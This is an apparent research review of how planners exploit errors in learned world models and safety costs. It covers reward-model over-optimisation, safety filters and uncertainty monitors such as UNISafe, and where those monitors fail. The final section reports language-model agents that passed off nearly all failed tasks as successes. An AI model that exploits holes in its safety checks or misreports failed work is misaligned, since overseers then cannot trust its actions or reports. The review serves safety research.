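The proof assumes only that the planner minimises predicted cost, so the result also holds when the cost includes a guardrail. A large weight λ magnifies errors in the predicted harm and therefore loosens the bound.

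The bound depends on the largest error among the candidates, but the validation loss is an average over the training distribution. A planner tries unusual actions, which lead to states that the data may not contain. A model can therefore have no error on its data and an arbitrarily large error on a plan that the search reaches. If the model overestimates the cost of a bad plan, this does no damage because the planner avoids the plan anyway. The danger is that the model assigns a bad plan a low cost. You and colleagues call the places where this happens "holes".

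In one of two simulated tasks, which involves pushing an object, three training runs ended with nearly the same validation loss but success rates of 78, 84 and 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, which is practically none. A measure of accuracy on the states that the planner visits had a correlation of 0.62 with success.

The theorem is solid, but the experiment is small, with three runs per setting, and it mostly compared models of similar quality. When the losses on a task differ by only a few per cent, a lack of correlation is weak evidence about a model with a tenth of the error. You and colleagues also report, as a negative result, that choosing models by the planner-based measure worked no better than choosing them by their success. The cautious conclusion is that a low average error is not evidence of safety under search,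 though large improvements in accuracy may well help. In a smaller observation that fits this, Tian and colleagues recalibrated one released model for the TwoRoom task, and its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012 while its adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7 to 10 per cent.

### Safety costs inside a search

Several groups have put a safety cost inside a planner, with better results than the arithmetic might suggest. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites LeCun's architecture as a precedent. One version of the system uses a form of CEM that keeps the plans with a predicted safety cost below a limit and picks the most rewarding of them. If too few plans qualify, it picks those with the lowest predicted safety cost. In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, SafeDreamer's safety cost came close to zero. A version that trains a policy inside the world model, without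 searching at each step, cut the safety cost by 94.3 per cent compared with an earlier method.

These agents kept learning while they acted. When the planner exploited an error in the model and hit an obstacle, the collision entered the training data and could correct the model. This defends against exploitation, but the harm has to happen first. Huang and colleagues also found that the model's size and training objective strongly affected safety, and they did not test whether a larger search would bring the violations back.

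*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) reports safety violations during training. Its method raised the predicted safety cost wherever the model was uncertain and adjusted the size of this penalty after each real episode. In small grid worlds that an agent could solve exactly, the version without a penalty broke the safety limit most often during training, and the adaptive version never did in 100 runs. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the adaptive version broke the limit in 1.7 of 100 training episodes on average. On a racing task with camera images, where any skid counted as a violation, it did so in 93 of 200. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) let the agent switch between planning and a directly learned policy because model errors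 can make planning unsafe, even though planning is usually assumed to be the safer mode.

LeCun proposes to keep the cost fixed and learn the dynamics, so it matters a great deal whether errors in the cost or in the dynamics do more harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the gap between the safety cost an agent imagines and the one it incurs is exactly the sum of these two errors. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested them separately, in a task where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disc or leaving the workspace. With noisy estimates of the distance to the hazards, the agent stopped short of the goal because it mistook safe areas for dangerous ones. With exact distances but a dynamics model that got the speed wrong by 80 per cent, it planned a safe path and then broke the constraints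 in three of five runs.

That second setup is close to a guardrail cost as LeCun describes it, because it applies a correct rule to a wrong prediction. The two outcomes probably differ because of how errors combine along a path. With random noise in the cost, a bad plan passes only if the noise is favourable at every hazardous step, while a single unfavourable value rejects a good plan. An error in the dynamics shifts the whole path at once, so every step looks safe. We can't estimate how often this happens from five runs with one very large error, but they suggest that hard-wiring the cost removes the less dangerous of the two errors.

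Some violations don't involve exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), between a fifth and a quarter of the episodes still ended in a violation, mostly after the model had flagged the plan as unsafe. In the flagged cases, the model's prediction was good enough to detect the danger, but the planner had no better plan and the system had no fallback.

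The best recent result comes from *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which had no violations in 288 benchmark trials. Its planner predicts in latent space, converts the predictions into physical positions, and accepts a plan only if those positions meet the constraints after allowing for prediction error. The result is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1 per cent. The method also needs constraints expressed as positions and distances, so it suits a robot arm better than an agent that handles a company's accounts.

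### The same problem in language models

Researchers have studied selection against a learned score most thoroughly in language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its score to train a language model or to pick the best of N sampled answers. If they optimise too hard for the score, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called reward-model over-optimisation, and it has the same structure as model exploitation because the search finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

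Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the pattern in 2023. They measured optimisation pressure by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far the selected answers depart from the model's ordinary ones. True quality at first grew in proportion to √K and then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a later finding that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples.

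How much pressure a reward model can take depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of human comparisons in the training data. Beyond K ≈ log M, more pressure brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The formula fitted the results closely.

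If the pressure K that a reward model can take grows with the logarithm of its data M, 500 times as much data only about doubles K. But when a system picks the best of N samples, K is roughly the logarithm of N, so N can grow in proportion to M. Ten times the data would then support about ten times as many candidates. On this account, a reward model can keep up with a growing search if its data grow as fast. The result concerns average quality, though, and a guardrail has to prevent rare and serious errors.

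*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) is closer to the guardrail case because its system combines a reward score with a safety filter. The system samples N answers, removes those the filter flags as unsafe and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. A few unsafe answers always get past the filter. If the reward model tends to overrate those answers, a larger N makes the system more likely to return one. In a toy example where 1 per cent of all candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, the chance of returning an unsafe answer rose from 2.3 per cent with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192.

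The effect was much weaker in real language models. On 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent with one sample to 13.4 per cent with 256 under one reward model. Under another reward model, with the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8 per cent. The second model tended to rank safe answers higher, so choosing from more samples made the system safer.

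This is the best evidence against treating exploitation as inevitable. Exploitation depends on whether the task score favours the unsafe candidates that the filter has missed. In robotics and in general agents it often will, because the harmful plan is frequently the quicker one. But designers can influence this, for example by choosing a task score that doesn't reward speed more than necessary. Wachi and colleagues also warn that their theory covers only independent samples. A planner such as CEM, which steers each round towards earlier high scores, might amplify errors more strongly, but they did not test that.

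### More search against better models

A general agent has many more possible plans than a robot choosing 25 small movements, and its developers have good reason to give it more computing time, since more search often means better results. It may also have a far more accurate world model. Under the normal distribution in the first example, better accuracy easily outweighs the effect of a larger search. Halving the error cuts the chance of a false pass among 9,000 candidates to about one in 110,000, and the search would have to grow to roughly 700 million candidates before the chance reached 50 per cent.

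Suppose instead that the model is nearly perfect except for holes where harmful plans look safe, and that one candidate in 10,000 falls into one. A search through 9,000 independent candidates then has a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan, and halving the model's error everywhere else does not change that chance. How well guardrail costs will work under heavy search therefore depends on whether larger models have fewer holes or only smaller errors outside them. In the Wall experiments, correct labels removed most of the failures, which shows that developers can close a hole once they know where it is. Running the search in a simulator first is a good way to find holes.

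The evidence that more search makes things worse is mixed. Doubling the number of iterations lowered success on Wall from 39 to 28 per cent but left Cube at 64 per cent. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration made no significant difference on any of the three main tasks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe with virtually any objective that judges outcomes, but that the right limit on capability avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. A cap on the search is one such limit, and the 10-iteration setting on Wall shows that a modest cap need not reduce success. Keeping plans close to familiar behaviour is another. For their language-model setup, Wachi and colleagues prove that this bounds the risk however many candidates the system samples, though it cannot remove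 the unsafe ones that the filter lets through.

The first example also shows that a cost inside the search is much more exposed to error than a filter outside it. A filter that receives a single harmful proposal wrongly accepts it with a probability of 0.135 per cent, or about one time in 740, while a planner that searches 9,000 such proposals is almost certain to find one that passes. The filter loses some of this advantage if it uses the same world model as the planner, because a plan chosen due to an error in that model will probably pass the filter too. This is a reason to prefer an independent monitor. If the filter's backup policy also comes from a search in the model, it may choose unfamiliar actions. And if the planner responds to each refusal by submitting another plan, the filter becomes part of the search. After 1,000 harmful proposals with independent errors, the chance that the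 filter has accepted at least one is 74 per cent, so a designer who wants the benefit of a separate filter also has to limit retries.

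## Can a world model tell when its predictions are wrong?

A planner could avoid situations where its world model predicts wrongly if it had a signal that identified them, but the most dangerous errors look like reliable predictions.

### How an unfamiliar hazard comes to look safe

Seo and colleagues produced such an error with their simulated car, which had to avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle. The world model's training data did not show what happens inside the rectangle. When the model predicted the outcome of a series of turns leading into the rectangle, the predicted car reached it and then reappeared somewhere safe, which would give the plan a low guardrail cost.

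This happens because training pushes a generative world model to produce latent states like those in its data. The data has no examples of a car inside the rectangle, so the model tends to produce the most similar state that the data does contain. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes the same effect in mazes. Given an unfamiliar layout, a model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.

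They call such errors hallucinations and identify two other forms. Impossible events start to appear in long predictions, as when the ball in a game of Pong jumps back into play after a point. A model can also ignore the proposed action and predict whatever usually happens next. That would be especially bad for a guardrail, because the model would predict the outcome of a gentle lift even if the plan were to jerk the bag of sweets upwards.

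### How UNISafe measures uncertainty

Seo and colleagues propose a remedy, UNISafe, which adds a warning signal to the safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues built.

1. Train the world model on recorded runs, some with labelled failures, and then freeze it.
2. Train an ensemble of small networks on the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The car had ten of these networks and the robot arms had five.
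3. For any proposed action, measure how much the networks disagree. Where they had plenty of data, they have learned nearly the same thing. Where they had little, their predictions still depend on their random starting weights, and so they differ.
4. Use held-out runs to set a threshold for disagreement.
5. Treat any prediction above the threshold as a failure, and learn the safety value and backup policy on that basis.

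Disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and leave out the randomness of the world. Each network therefore predicts a probability distribution f, with a mean and a variance, and the measure compares two quantities:

u = H( (f₁ + … + fₖ) / k ) − ( H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ) ) / k

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of the pooled predictions. Suppose two networks predict how far the bag will swing. If both predict 9 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, u is 0, because they agree about how random the swing is. If one predicts 5 cm and the other 9 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With the same means and a standard deviation of 5 cm, u is only 0.08, because the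 gap between the means is small compared with the randomness both networks expect.

For the last step, Seo and colleagues change the margin ℓ(z), the number that is negative when a latent state z counts as a failure:

ℓ′(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(q − u) }

Here q is the threshold and κ (kappa) is a positive constant. With κ = 1 and q = 0.5, if the scene looks fine, with ℓ(z) = 0.8, but u is 0.7, the new margin is −0.2, which counts as a failure. The filter learns its safety value from this margin, so it also avoids states from which the robot could no longer return to familiar ones. In an extended version, if even the backup action produces disagreement above the threshold, the robot stops and a person has to take over.

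### Results with blocks and towers

In the largest test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
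| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness not subtracted | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, though one run in five still failed. Without the subtraction (last row), the filter also steered away from ordinary randomness and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

The benefit was larger with another policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs. This policy failed in 44 per cent of runs without a filter and 51 per cent with the plain filter. With UNISafe, it failed in 15 per cent of runs and left 28 per cent unfinished. When the researchers varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, UNISafe again roughly halved the failures of both policies.

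The researchers also tried a softer approach that resembles a weighted guardrail cost. They trained a policy on a reward minus half the disagreement at each step. The policy failed in 63 per cent of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26 per cent. They report only one weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. However, an agent can accept any weighted penalty in exchange for progress.

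A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 runs, 90 of which ended in collapse. The researchers then replayed 50 other recordings in which the tower had fallen, this time with a filter active. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe, even though the researchers had made the plain filter more cautious to help it. But every replayed run had originally ended in collapse, so the test did not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good run. The tower also had the same arrangement as in training.

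A simpler warning would check whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues tried this with a car whose training data contained no failures, and the filter rated 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent when it used disagreement as the signal. If the model predicts a jump to a safe spot, the predicted state looks normal, and only the combination of starting state and action is unusual. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores hardly separated failures from successes among plans that a planner had selected.

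Checking the predicted state in smaller pieces may work better. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector for world models whose latent state is a grid, with one cell for each patch of the scene. Hallucinations tend to be local, so an error can stand out in one patch even when the scene as a whole looks normal. The method can then correct only the suspicious cells. But such a detector has little evidence of an error when a false prediction is plausible in every patch.

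### What the conformal guarantee covers

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal calibration. For the block task, the researchers held out 100 runs and, for each run, found the level that disagreement stayed below on 95 per cent of the steps. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold.

The guarantee comes from ranking the runs by level. If a new run is of the same kind as the 100 held-out runs, its level is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the lowest 96 is 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a new familiar run will stay below the threshold on at least 95 per cent of its steps.

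This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it does not limit the number of missed hazards. Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to familiar data. They could not calibrate on the unfamiliar hazards they wanted to catch because, by definition, they had no examples of them.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar actions, but it doesn't limit how many novel hazards pass. In a simplified example with single actions, the threshold passes 95 per cent of familiar actions, and an agent considers 10,000 familiar actions and 100 novel hazards. About 500 familiar actions set off false alarms, which the guarantee allows. If 40 of the hazards produce low disagreement, they pass and the guarantee still holds. It would hold even if all 100 passed. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would block about 2,000 harmless actions, and it would still pass those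 40 hazards if their disagreement were as low as that of a typical familiar action.

The example also shows that an alarm is weak evidence of danger, since only 60 of the 560 alarms, about one in nine, come from a novel hazard. Seo and colleagues argue that a prediction above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar because such values are rare in familiar data, but that doesn't follow if unfamiliar situations are even rarer.

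Two practical problems weaken the guarantee further. In the Jenga test, the researchers had only 30 held-out runs and aimed for 90 per cent. That figure is an average over all the sets of 30 they might have collected, and the true rate for any one set could easily be 85 per cent. The filter also changes the runs it supervises. Cao and Bansal point out that interventions by their own calibrated filter can lead to recovery movements that the calibration runs did not contain, so the new runs are no longer of the same kind.

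Calibration is still useful. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold for the car by 0.3, the share of unsafe states that the filter rated as safe rose from 5 to 56 per cent. The guarantee from Mootz and colleagues limits missed hazards, but it requires labelled examples of those hazards.

Some hazards come from randomness that the world model has learned correctly. When a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the egg may land the right way up or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath. UNISafe scores an action by its average result, so it can accept one that usually works but sometimes fails badly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead trains an adversary to pick the worst next state within a calibrated range, and trains the filter to handle that state. On a real robot arm, this lowered the failure rate from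 44 to 13 per cent.

LeCun's suggestion that a planner could optimise for the worst case has a similar aim. But Seo and Bajcsy restrict the adversary to states that resemble the training data, because otherwise it would generate impossible disasters and the robot would do nothing. Their method therefore protects against bad outcomes that resemble the training data but doesn't consider unfamiliar hazards.

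### Disagreement that fades during a long prediction

UNISafe checks one step at a time, but a planner needs a warning that covers a whole plan. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement grows with error over longer predictions. The researchers used world models with the same basic architecture as UNISafe's on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. The model predicted 50 steps ahead without new observations. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

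Disagreement began high from unfamiliar starting states but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones, where it stayed low throughout. In both cases, the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The predictions also overestimated rewards.

Berger and colleagues think that each prediction is drawn back towards regions the model has seen often, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real body is somewhere else. The jumping car looks like a sudden case of this. But when a different kind of model, which works directly with joint positions and speeds, started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, so the error was at least visible.

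The evidence for this pull comes from inspecting two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers call it an observation, not a definitive finding. The finding that error grew while disagreement did not is better supported, by 500 predictions for each model and type of starting state. All the tasks were simulated, though, and the models were small.

How much this matters for a guardrail depends on how the agent uses the signal. Suppose disagreement is 0.9 at the first step of a 50-step plan and 0.1 at every later step. The average is 0.12, so a planner that compares the average with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the plan. UNISafe would catch this case because its safety value keeps the worst margin over the plan. A guardrail cost should likewise apply its uncertainty limit to every step.

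That does not help when an error builds up gradually from a familiar start, but frequent observation does. When Berger and colleagues gave the model a new observation before each step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and it no longer overestimated rewards. A robot's camera can supply these observations, but an agent that plans a month of purchases gets most of its results too late to use them this way.

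Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve it. If they are right, developers would have to change the world model itself. They have not tested this, and their results cover only one family of models.

### Are hallucinations a data problem?

Hansen and Wang are more optimistic. They argue that world models hallucinate mainly where they have too little data, so developers can predict the errors and prevent them by collecting more. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to Atari games, and devised three warning signals that need no extra training:

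- Turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result differs from the original prediction.
- Measure how much the prediction wavers while the model is generating it.
- Generate the prediction several times with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the model's error. The signals also scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at detecting predictions that were no better than repeating the last frame, where 0.5 is chance. But the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 by itself, so the signals added almost nothing to the rule that scenes with more movement are harder to predict. They were more useful for detecting predictions that ignored the action, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80 for movement.

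These results don't necessarily contradict *Biased Dreams*, because the two papers measured different things. Hansen and Wang compared thousands of sequences and found that the signals were higher where predictions were worse. Berger and colleagues followed predictions over time and found that disagreement did not rise as the error grew. A signal can rank situations well and still fail to show that a particular prediction is going wrong. The architectures also differ, and Hansen and Wang's sequences were 24 frames long, about half the length of those Berger and colleagues used. Neither paper used its signal to check plans that a planner had picked because they scored well on its objective. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this is the hardest case, because a planner that avoids uncertainty will favour plans for which the model's predictions are wrong but its uncertainty is low.

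### What broader training data would change

There is good evidence that more data removes many of these errors. Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 careful drives that kept clear of an obstacle, plus a varying number of random drives. With 10 random drives, the plain filter classified about 79 per cent of states correctly and UNISafe about 93 per cent, giving safe and unsafe states equal weight. With 500, both reached 97 per cent, so the uncertainty signal no longer improved accuracy once the data covered the hazard.

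Hansen and Wang found something similar for perception. Their model's image encoder worked well on the 200 training tasks but very badly on ten new ones. Encoders that other groups trained on far larger image collections did about equally well on both sets of tasks. A general agent trained on a large part of the world's video should therefore make fewer perceptual errors than a laboratory robot.

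Predicting the effects of actions was harder. Hansen and Wang changed the training so that rare tasks came up as often as common ones. This improved predictions on the 200 familiar tasks but made no difference on the ten new ones, where predictions remained far worse than repeating the last frame. In support of their argument, the re-encoding signal did warn of these errors, as it was over three times as high on the new tasks before further training as after it. That training used only 50 runs of each new task and made the predictions better than repeating the last frame.

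Fifty runs are easy to collect in a simulator, but developers would need about 50 million recorded episodes to get 50 examples of a hazard that occurs once in a million. They can find or stage examples of rare hazards they already know about, but not of hazards nobody has thought of. Some known hazards, such as a fatal mix-up of medicines, are also too harmful to stage outside a simulator. So broader data would probably make hallucinations much rarer overall, with the remaining ones concentrated in unusual situations.

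More data also doesn't correct an error that all the data share. Suppose every training video showed a bag that someone had secretly sealed. All five networks in the ensemble would learn that the sweets stay in however the arm grips the bag, so their predictions would agree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation does not guarantee a correct prediction. Disagreement can also stay low when the world changes after training, as Cao and Bansal found with a slippery road.

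Disagreement also may not remain a useful signal in very large models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves that when the members of an ensemble are themselves ensembles, disagreement between them shrinks towards zero as each member grows. It shows the effect with random forests, which are collections of decision trees. If a large neural network behaves like a collection of smaller ones, several large networks could agree even where they have little data. UNISafe avoids part of this problem by using small separate networks, but Seo and colleagues concede that these may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

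Language models offer some evidence about what broad data can achieve, since they have trained on far more varied material than any robot. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested them in controlled environments where the correct answer is always known, and it treats their hallucinations as failures of world modelling. It sorts the errors into perception, memory, causality and uncertainty, and reports that frontier models still had many of these problems. Newer models may do better, but training on very broad data had not eliminated hallucinations by May 2026.

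### The cost of avoiding everything new

UNISafe treats every unfamiliar prediction as a failure. This makes sense for a Jenga tower, because most unfamiliar ways of pushing one will knock it over, but it makes less sense where most unfamiliar things are harmless.

Even in the simulated car test, the filter would have treated driving away from the obstacle as a failure, because the model had never seen the safe area beyond the edge of the map. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. They could do this because they knew which unfamiliar places were safe, which the designers of a general agent usually won't know.

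A safety filter may also hinder a robot's work more as the environment becomes more complex. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they altered the timing of the model or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classing states as unfamiliar and switching to the backup policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks' predictions disagreed more often because this task involves more varied movements and contacts than driving a simulated car.

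Suppose an office assistant weighs 1,000 actions in a week, 300 of them are unfamiliar, and 3 of those would do harm. A filter that detected novelty perfectly and blocked every unfamiliar action would prevent the 3 harmful actions but also block 297 harmless ones. People want a general agent largely because it can handle new tasks, so they would soon switch the filter off or raise its threshold.

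An agent that avoids everything new also never gathers the data that would make its model more reliable. Hansen and Wang instead used their re-encoding signal to guide exploration. A planner searched for the actions with the highest predicted hallucination and carried them out to collect training data. After further training on this data, the agent's average score on the ten new tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33, close to the 0.36 it reached with data from human players. Exploring this way closes gaps efficiently in a simulator, but in the real world it would send the agent to the places where its guardrail is least reliable. Developers would therefore have to confine such exploration to simulators or to actions they can undo.

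The agent could also ask a person, much as the extended version of UNISafe stops when even its backup action is too uncertain. If each check takes one minute, checking the 300 unfamiliar actions in the example would take five hours a week, and the checker would have to recognise the three harmful ones. That much checking may be reasonable for an agent that orders medicines, but it is hard to justify for one that books meeting rooms.

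## What happens when the world changes and the model does not?

A world model can also be wrong about situations that look familiar, because the world has changed since training. Motors wear out, roads freeze and suppliers change their delivery days, while the model keeps predicting what used to happen.

Suppose a car's world model learned that the car moves 0.05 m per step, but on a wet road it moves 0.075 m. Over a ten-step plan, the model predicts 0.5 m of travel and the car covers 0.75 m. That 0.25 m error can use up the whole safety margin in front of an obstacle. Observing the car after each step stops the error from accumulating from one plan to the next, but every new ten-step plan is still off by 0.25 m.

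Delayed observations cause a different error. The model may predict motion perfectly but start from an old position. If images arrive ten steps late, a car at normal speed is 0.5 m beyond where it appears to be. Designers who know the delay can correct for it by running the model forward through the ten actions the car has already taken. This correction fails when the dynamics have changed, because the model's forward prediction is wrong.

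### Why earlier filters missed a slippery road

Cao and Bansal tested both kinds of error. In their slippery-road test, the car sped up by half when it entered the slippery zone at step 10, and none of the earlier filters kept it from hitting the obstacle.

The ensemble disagreement that UNISafe uses stayed below its threshold until the collision. Across the map, disagreement was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it. This is expected because the networks had all trained on the same drives, without a slippery zone, and the car's position and steering were both familiar. Only the outcome was new, and the networks make their predictions before it occurs.

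*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduced ACoFi, a filter that should have had a better chance because it adjusts its threshold in response to what happens. Before an action a, it estimates the resulting safety as Q(z, a). After the action, it encodes the new observation as z′ and computes a second estimate, R, by putting V(z′) into the safety Bellman equation. The score is max(Q − R, 0). A high score means the first estimate was too optimistic, and the filter then requires a larger margin.

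In the slippery zone, the score stayed at zero for several steps. For example, if Q was 0.60 and R is now 0.62, the score is zero because the car appears slightly safer than expected. The car may be closer to the obstacle than the model predicted, but V still rates its position as if the car were moving at normal speed and could turn away in time. Q and R both contain this error, so they stay close to each other. As Cao and Bansal put it, the score measures self-consistency, and a wrong model can still be self-consistent.

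ACoFi did better in its own tests. In a simulated driving task with movable obstacles, ACoFi at its strictest setting cut the number of unsafe steps to 20 per 1,000, from 140 with a fixed threshold. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, so an error in that value could hide a real danger. In their other task, they varied the car's speed at random around its training value. The model was therefore still right on average, which makes this an easier test than a lasting 50 per cent increase in speed.

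### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's error directly:

1. Predict the next latent state ẑ, carry out the action, and encode the new observation as z.
2. Measure the distance between the two, e = ‖z − ẑ‖, and add it to a record of past errors.
3. Use the record to choose a radius that should cover the next error most of the time.
4. Search all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
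5. If this worst case falls to the safety threshold or below, switch to the backup policy.

While the model is accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers capped the radius because a very wide search would include latent states that match no possible scene, and they set the cap from held-out runs.

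The researchers also tested the filter on the simulated arm with the globe and the vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then doubled or halved the time step the model assumed, or delayed its observations by up to four steps. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and failed far less often than ACoFi or the plain latent filter. Only UNISafe failed less often, but it frequently stalled.

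The new filter also left more tasks unfinished under these changes, partly because the policy doing the task had never learned to resume after an interruption. Cao and Bansal consider this less serious than an irreversible failure such as a toppled vase, because a stopped arm can continue.

The 480 hardware runs with the tomato covered three conditions, each with 20 failed and 20 successful throws for each filter. All four filters did well under ordinary conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe did so because the jerk was an unfamiliar action.

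In the last condition, images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late. The best of the older filters rescued 50 per cent fewer throws than the new one. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe responded too weakly because old images still look like training images. The new filter detected that the images didn't fit the arm's recent actions. With 20 failed throws per condition, the gap is at most ten rescues, so its exact size is uncertain. The replays also followed fixed recordings, so UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in simulation.

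### What the adaptive radius guarantees

The filter sets its radius by adaptive conformal inference, a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold in advance and assumes exchangeability. The adaptive version corrects itself after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the working value at step t, and λ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). The radius is chosen to exceed a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, so lowering αₜ widens it. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With these values, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

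Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches α however the data change. After T steps, the difference is at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ)

With Cao and Bansal's settings, this is 17/T after T steps. After 1,000 steps, the average is within 1.7 percentage points of the target. After 100 steps, which take the real arm less than seven seconds, it could be off by 17 points. The average also doesn't limit when the misses happen, so they could all come in the two seconds before a collision.

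The upper limit on the radius weakens the guarantee further. For the real arm, Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees, with 75 per cent probability, that errors exceed the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold after the world changes or once the filter starts to intervene. The experiments are better evidence for this filter than the theorem.

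A more basic limit is that the filter can react only after an error has appeared. The car had a few steps on the slippery surface before it reached the obstacle, but if the first surprising step does the harm, the filter has no earlier error to react to. The filter also doesn't learn the car's new speed. It still computes its safety value from the old dynamics and adds a margin around it.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method meant to act earlier by forecasting how conditions will change. The method tightens the safety limits when the agent may not adapt fast enough, and it led to fewer violations than fixed limits in a simulated motorway merge. LeCun's design could adopt this without giving up fixed guardrails if the definition of harm stayed the same and only the margin around it varied. But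 the method depends on correctly recognising the current conditions and forecasting the next ones.

### Silent changes in software

General agents work with software, rules and people, all of which can change without notice. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect agents built from language models. These agents learn what to expect from a tool and act on those expectations, though they don't search over a separate world model.

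Each agent first completed a task such as scheduling a meeting. The researchers then changed one detail of the service, for example by renaming the participants field from "attendees" to "guests", and gave the agent another task of the same kind. The service still accepted requests that used "attendees" but ignored that field, so it returned the usual confirmation and added the meeting to the calendar with no participants.

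All the agents could find complete documentation with one search. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 per cent of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with no experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent. The experienced agents looked up the documentation in at most 6 per cent of runs and reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. A notice that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46 to 50 per cent.

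The remedy that worked best overall resembles Cao and Bansal's. When the researchers told agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch, success rose to 91 per cent, but this took more than twice as many model calls. An agent also has to act on what it sees. In another test, the service returned the stored entry after every request, which raised success from 45 to 79 per cent. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong entry and did not correct it.

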